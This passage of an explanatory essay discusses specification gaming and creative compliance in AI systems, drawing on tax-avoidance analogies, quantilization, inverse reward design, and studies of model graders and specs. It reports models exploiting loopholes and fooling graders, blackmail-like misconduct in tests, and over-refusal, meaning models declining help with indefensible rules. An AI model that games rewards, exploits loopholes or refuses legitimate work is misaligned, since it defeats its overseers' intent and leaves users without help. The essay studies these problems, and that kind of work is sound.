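These are large reductions, but three of the rules became easier to apply partly because they now require less. People can disagree about whether a cake recipe "opposes" torture, but it plainly does not promote torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet if a user praises torture, an optimizer could use the new rule to ignore the remark, whereas the old rule required an objection.

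All twelve readings also came from one model, so they may share its mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's author intended. A rule that everyone reads the same way is also easier for an optimizer to predict.

### The choices of Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies combine a few fixed prohibitions with broad room for judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of factors and priorities for the model to weigh. Anthropic argues that rules may fail to anticipate a situation, and that a highly capable model deserves the kind of trust people place in experienced professionals, who don't work from rigid checklists. It still sets some "hard constraints" on things Claude should never do, and explains its reasoning because it wants Claude to understand the constraints and ideally agree with them. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic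 Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, cites a ban on helping with biological weapons as one such constraint, and reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses.

Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that Claude's constitution supplements its principles with definitions, ranked priorities and many worked examples. Such examples make a standard more predictable, though some readers of the British accounting standard FRS 5 came to treat its examples as rules.

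OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. OpenAI aims to give users and developers as much freedom as safety allows. A "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. The safety rule prevails over a user's request for help with a bomb, but a request for a humorous insult usually overrides a lower-ranking default against abuse. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that most of the document is guidelines that developers and users can override.

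OpenAI tells its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. In the airline case, the airline's policy would outrank the passenger's request, so a workaround that defeated the policy's purpose would be wrong even if it complied with every word. The model would still have to work out what that purpose was. A written instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully reflect the document.

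Fixed prohibitions make most sense where one mistake could be catastrophic and legitimate exceptions are rare. A model that will never help with biological weapons may turn away an honest researcher, but nobody can argue it into making an exception. The prohibition still works as a standard when it comes to what it covers, because somebody has to judge whether explaining how a virus spreads counts as help with a weapon.

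### How reliable the graders are

Model graders do well on concrete questions and less well on open-ended ones. In *Blind Refusal*, GPT-5.4 graded answers to people who wanted help getting around a rule, and two human reviewers checked 200 of its verdicts. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Grader and each reviewer |
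|---|---|
| Did the answer help, deflect or refuse? | 0.89 and 0.93 |
| Did it consider whether the rule deserved obedience? | 0.59 and 0.51 |
| Did it cite a harm separate from breaking the rule? | 0.56 and 0.50 |

On the concrete question, the grader agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other. On the other two, it erred mostly by giving credit that the reviewers would have withheld. When it denied credit, the reviewers agreed at least 96 percent of the time. A study can allow for a known bias like this, but a model trained to earn the grader's credit could learn to sound reflective without considering anything.

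Even without such a bias, selecting the highest-scoring answers makes them look better than they are, just as choosing the robot with the lowest damage estimate makes it look safer than it is. Training that favors those answers will favor some that scored well because they fooled the grader.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that training with a general grader can also make a model's behavior worse. When they rewarded the model only for complying with the specification, its score for carrying out harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7. Rewarding it only for meeting a checklist written for each task lowered the harm score to 16.1, but did little to prevent blackmail and similar conduct. Multiplying the two rewards, so that an answer had to do well on both, lowered the harm score to 14.9 and cut misconduct in the blackmail tests from 79.1 to 9.0 percent. In a pilot with simpler prompts,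 the general grader passed every sampled answer that the model wrote with the specification in view, so its scores could not guide training.

Those improvements also appeared on outside benchmarks, so they were not just inflated scores. Optimizing harder against the graders brought no further improvement. Imitating the best-graded answers left misconduct in the blackmail tests at 3.8 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for reinforcement learning, though the two methods differ in other ways.

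In this experiment, one model wrote the tasks, answered them and graded the answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that such training can reinforce flawed values in the specification. It may also preserve the model's blind spots, since Liu and colleagues' trained model recognized only 37 percent of its own exploits. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they picked out good examples with the preference model from their ordinary training than when they used a language model that simply checked whether the assistant had behaved well. They concluded that the preference model was poorly calibrated for situations where an AI acts on its own.

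### Refusing to help with absurd rules

A model that judges by purpose should detect when a rule has no good purpose, or when applying it would be unfair. *Blind Refusal* tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were fair. The others came from bodies with no right to impose them, were unjust or absurd in content, were applied unfairly, or allowed a justified exception. Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models declined to help with 75.4 percent of the requests about indefensible rules.

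Many of those requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, but the models still declined 59.6 percent of the requests that did not. The declined requests include those where the model sympathized and suggested an appeal or a lawyer, which may be good advice even if it leaves the user's problem unsolved.

In 57.5 percent of the cases with indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but they often refused anyway. A model can therefore recognize that a rule lacks a good purpose and still follow it. Llama similarly understood that the user wanted more than one ring but handed over only one.

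Making models more willing to help does not solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests about indefensible rules, the highest rate, but also with a third of requests about fair rules. Training a model to stop exploiting loopholes could cause the opposite problem by making it defend every rule. Tests therefore need to include both fair and indefensible rules.

### Legal alignment and the pace of law

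In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Developers can make systems comply with the content of laws, adapt legal methods of interpretation to guide a system's reasoning, or use legal structures as models for trust and cooperation. They argue that law has more public legitimacy than a document written by a company. They treat compliance with law as a minimum standard of conduct and expect developers to use other methods as well.

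Their list of design decisions includes whether a system should interpret laws by text or by purpose. That decision largely determines whether a law-abiding system will practice creative compliance. A system that follows only the text could use every loophole McBarnet described and still count as aligned with the law.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, treats law more as a coach for AI systems than as an umpire that penalizes them. In his example, a user asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The assistant must work out whether the user wants to see the race or would prefer a cheaper room in the next city. Long-standing legal doctrines address such questions. An agent owes loyalty to the person who gives the instructions, so the assistant may not choose a worse room because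 the hotel pays the assistant's developer a higher commission. Contracts also contain implied terms, such as good faith and reasonableness.

These duties address creative compliance more directly than a general instruction to obey the law. An employee who owes a duty of good faith can't defend a trick by pointing to the wording of an instruction. But in Boeglin's account, the AI owes these duties mainly to the user. A loyal tax assistant might look harder for loopholes, and only its obligations to the rest of society would hold it back. Boeglin also expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and designed for humans.

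Law may also be too slow. FRS 5 took nine years to write, and the ruling on UBS's bonuses came twelve years after the scheme. Liu and colleagues' model was still finding new exploits after dozens of rounds of patches. If many companies had such models, each could present a plausible new argument, and courts would have to consider every one while the conduct continued. Companies can also study a published law in private, but a regulator may not see their plans until they act.

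Governments can use the same tools to search a draft for loopholes before publishing it, though next year's models may find loopholes that this year's missed. They can also require permission before certain activities begin or warn, as Britain did in 2004, that later corrections will apply from an earlier date. AI developers can respond faster than legislatures because they can reword an instruction in an afternoon, but somebody must notice the exploit first.

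In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with high-level principles for the most advanced AI systems and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, so detailed rules would soon be out of date, while broad principles would need fewer revisions. They also assume that regulators start with limited expertise, and they call for close outside oversight and an urgent effort to build that expertise. Without that expertise, the companies would largely decide for themselves what the principles require.

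## Changing the optimizer instead of the limit

McBarnet doubted that new law alone would end creative compliance, so she also called for taxpayers and their advisers to change their attitude. Tax authorities were already trying to change attitudes when she wrote in 2001. The Australian Taxation Office was linking tax to schools, hospitals and roads, and Britain's Inland Revenue planned to promote paying tax as a "badge of good citizenship". McBarnet replied that an appeal for compliance does not address the problem, because a company with an orphan subsidiary also claims to comply.

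### Campaigns to change attitudes to tax

In 2009 Britain introduced a voluntary code meant to change how banks think about tax avoidance. Banks that adopt it promise to follow the spirit of tax law as well as its letter, and HMRC's *The Code commitments* equates the spirit with Parliament's intentions. According to HMRC's *The Code of Practice on Taxation for Banks* (2025), 314 banks, including UBS, had adopted the code by March 2025, and six had not. Over the previous year HMRC found no breaches, and the banks that had adopted the code disclosed no avoidance schemes.

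HMRC reported in *The Code of Practice on Taxation for Banks Annual Report 2015* (2015) that banks were stepping back from tax avoidance by early 2013, and called the code a significant factor in their change of attitude. This is hard to check because nearly every bank signed the code, leaving few for comparison. Lawyers in a press report that Tax Journal reprinted expected the code to make little difference, and one thought lower profits had already reduced banks' appetite for aggressive schemes. HMRC can also publicly name a bank that breaks the code, so some banks may be protecting their reputations without having changed their attitude.

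HMRC invites banks to ask in advance about any transaction whose tax result might go against Parliament's intentions. No bank did so in the year to March 2025. HMRC attributes this partly to better understanding and changing attitudes, but the record would look the same if banks with doubtful plans had stopped asking.

A 2016 British reform makes a better test because it covered only some companies. It required large businesses to publish their tax strategies, so that public opinion would discourage avoidance. The ESG Initiative at the Wharton School describes a study of 206 British multinationals, 69 of which had to publish. NHH's *Top publication by Elisa Casi-Eberhard* (2025) reports that companies under the mandate wrote more about tax in their annual reports but used more boilerplate, and that their tax planning did not change significantly. Their response to the rule resembled creative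 compliance. The researchers conclude that the mandate led firms to "portray themselves as good tax citizens without changing their practices".

Other results are more encouraging. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) compared large listed European companies with smaller ones from 2019 to 2023 and found no overall effect of reputational pressure on the share of profit paid in tax. But in energy and utilities and in real estate, that share began to rise after 2021, by 5 to 8 percentage points, mostly among companies that seemed to care about their reputation. Nyenrode Business University reports that Maarten Siglé's 2019 dissertation found less aggressive tax practice under cooperative programs such as the Dutch one, in which large companies and the tax authority work together on the basis of trust. Joining the Dutch program is voluntary, so more cautious companies may be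 the most likely to join.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

The closest thing a delivery robot has to an attitude toward its owner's rules is the procedure it uses to turn a written score into a choice. A designer can change that procedure without changing the score.

Jessica Taylor proposed one such change, *quantilization*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful human, would take each action. It ranks the actions by the written score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under D.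 With q = 0.1, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of what the trusted source does.

Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it up to a total of one multiplies each kept action's probability by 1/q. If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's share, only part of that share survives. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of taking any action a satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

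Let h(a) be the harm that the written score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected uncounted harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base level, or ten times when q = 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions cause the harm.

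Suppose the robot's score is its reward minus 5 for each point of recorded damage. The fast and slow routes then score 5 each. The storeroom has no sensors, so the 2 points of harm done there go unrecorded and that route scores 9. Careful human couriers cut through the storeroom on one trip in a hundred.

| How the robot chooses | Trips through the storeroom | Average score | Average unrecorded harm |
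|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the couriers (q = 1) | 1% | 5.04 | 0.02 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2% | 5.08 | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 5.40 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 9 | 2 |
| Maximizes the score | 100% | 9 | 2 |

The bound is exact here, and the outcome depends heavily on q. A designer who doesn't know how often the couriers use the storeroom can't tell that q = 0.1 is tolerable but q = 0.01 is useless.

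Quantilization also limits how often the robot takes good routes that the couriers rarely use. The engineer's safer route, which earns 8 and does 0.1 points of recorded damage, scores 7.5. If the couriers used it once in a thousand trips, a robot quantilizing with q = 0.1 would use it at most once in a hundred. If the couriers never used it, the robot wouldn't either.

The guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the level in the base distribution, so it offers little protection when that level is already high. Suppose a tax assistant learns from advisers' past plans, and the tenth that save the most tax are all abusive. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks plans by tax saved will propose an abusive one every time. This is within the guarantee, which allows ten times the base level of harm.

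The bound also assumes that the robot chooses a whole plan at once. If it quantilizes at every step instead, the factors multiply, and after six steps with q = 0.1 a harmful sequence can be a million times as likely as under the base distribution. The bound further requires that uncounted harm is never negative. If the couriers do as much unrecorded good on one route as harm on another, the average uncounted harm is zero, but the quantilizer may select only the harmful route.

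Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization gives the best possible guarantee when the uncounted part of the reward has an upper limit and the designer knows only its average under the base distribution. When that part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested the method in three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a standard learning program leaned until it fell over. Programs that maximized the faulty score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat a program that imitated all the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation, so much of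 the protection probably came simply from imitating people. A small q also leaves little data to learn from. The pinball task had 380 recorded games, and the best 1 percent is about four games. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Developers of language models already do something similar when they sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, so the expected uncounted harm is at most N times the base level. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied this method in models that control robots and found that it increasingly selected actions with overly optimistic scores as N grew. Choosing an action at random, with higher-scoring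 actions more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly, and no single setting was best on both of the paper's measures under every type of scoring error.

### Treating the score as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the robot try to work out what the designer meant, which quantilization does not do. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

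They assume that a designer tends to choose a written reward that produces good behavior in the training environment. If w̃ is the written reward, w a candidate for the intended one, and M̃ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta \cdot \text{average true reward under } w \text{ of a robot that follows } \tilde{w} \text{ in } \tilde{M}\bigr)$$

where β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

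Suppose the owner tested the robot only in the hall and on the slow route, with the storeroom locked. The robot would have behaved the same way in those tests whether the reward penalized storeroom trips heavily or not at all. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either version, and the robot has only its prior beliefs about storerooms to go on. It does have evidence about the hall, where a wrong penalty would have shown up in testing.

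A robot that is unsure may still enter the storeroom unless it also plans cautiously. If each point of damage subtracts 5, a storeroom trip is worth 9 if it does no harm and −1 if it does 2 points of damage, while the tested routes are worth 5. A robot that maximizes its average reward will therefore go in if it puts the chance of no harm above 60 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case over a sample of candidate rewards. Because the storeroom's worst case is −1, the robot stays out, even though nobody listed the storeroom as forbidden and no sensor recorded damage there.

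Their experiment used a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's training map had no lava, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. A robot that optimized the reward as written often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly went around it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for certain new squares, and the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified.

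The method depends on the robot noticing that a place is new. The robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target. If the delivery robot's map marks the storeroom as one more corridor, the robot has no reason to be cautious. The candidate rewards it considers must also include one close to the correct reward.

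A cautious robot also misses good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and it would avoid the engineer's new route too. They expect that asking the designer will be the better response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to language models by lowering an answer's score when the reward model's estimate for it is uncertain.

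Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to ordinary conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are. Llama could draw that kind of inference, even though it handed over a single ring when the user asked for "some". But inverse reward design has the robot plan for the purpose it infers, whereas Llama's prompt had given it another goal.

### Training models to follow intent

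Developers can try to train that priority into a language model. Kutasov and colleagues added ethical reasons to the training examples, and *SIGMA* rewarded answers only if they did well on two separate checks. Both methods sharply reduced blackmail and similar misconduct. The results are less direct evidence about loopholes, where a model can believe it is behaving well.

The habit of exploiting a scoring system can carry over to new settings. Liu and colleagues' model later found planted loopholes in settings it had not trained on. Whether the habit also leads to other kinds of misconduct is a separate question. In *SIGMA*, a model rewarded only for a general grader's approval carried out harmful requests somewhat more readily. The model may have learned to please graders, or the grader may simply have approved too many harmful answers.

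Good conduct can also stay confined to the training cases, which apparently happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. Anthropic stopped the airline workarounds by rewording the policy. That fix gives no reason to expect the model to respect the purpose of the next badly worded policy. If a grader gives credit for discussing a rule's purpose, training may produce more discussion without changing conduct, a risk the British tax mandate also faced.

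### Whether an optimizer can respond to a norm

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that no such training can succeed. Sarma uses *norm* to mean a standard, such as "do not assert without evidence", that applies in situations no list of rules covers. To be governed by norms, a system must have some boundaries that it will not trade for anything else, and must be able to stop when one is threatened, even if continuing would score higher.

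Sarma holds that models trained by RLHF can do neither, because training compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A heavier penalty only raises the number of points needed to outweigh it. Sarma treats jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses, as evidence that the supposed boundary fails once compliance scores higher than refusal.

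That fairly describes a fixed penalty, but not a constraint. Suppose the reward for the fast route rises from 10 to 1,000. A robot with a fixed penalty of 5 per point of damage takes that route every time. A robot that maximizes reward under the limit of 0.5 still takes it on only three trips in eight. The limit stays at 0.5, while its shadow price rises from 5 to 1,242.5.

A *lexical* ordering is stricter still. It compares options on one criterion, here harm, and uses a second, here reward, only to break ties, so no amount of reward can make up for extra harm. Sarma objects that a lexical system must at some point stop improving the first value and turn to the second, and that the first value becomes tradeable at that point. The objection applies if the system stops at "good enough", but a strict lexical ordering has no such point. A strict ordering is hardly usable, though, because a robot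 that puts avoiding damage first would always take the slow route, and would stay in its dock if it could.

Sarma's argument is stronger on how constraints work in practice. A language model's training may include a limit, but the finished model contains only learned tendencies, and a clever prompt can overcome those. A separate filter does block the actions it recognizes, however high the reward. Sarma replies that this is external management, and that it shows the model itself has no norms. Whether the model has norms may matter a great deal to somebody assigning moral responsibility, but an owner who wants less broken stock can use the filter either way.

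The argument also moves too quickly from how a system was trained to how it operates. Sarma's proof covers systems that maximize an objective at every step. A deployed language model produces text using habits that its training reward shaped, without computing that reward. Sarma answers the objection that evolution optimized humans too by saying that evolution produced creatures that follow their own internal mechanisms and do not calculate fitness. The same answer could be given for a trained network, and whether training has produced anything like a firm boundary inside one is then an empirical question. Sarma makes that question difficult to settle by holding that outside observation can establish only the absence of the required mechanism.

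Systems that infer purposes also pose a difficulty for the argument. Sarma writes that a constrained optimizer "merely avoids the enumerated list", but the robot in the lava experiment optimized throughout and avoided lava, which no one had listed. It had no absolute boundary, since it would still have crossed the lava if every candidate reward had made the crossing worthwhile, but it did respond to something its designer wanted and had failed to write down.

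That response matters more for creative compliance than whether a boundary is tradeable. An optimizer that never breaks the letter of a rule can still exploit any gap in it. A robot that would never exceed its damage limit for any reward can still drive through the storeroom on half its trips, because the limit counts only the damage its sensors record. NMB's directors likewise did not need to break a rule about gold or wine when they could be paid in platinum.
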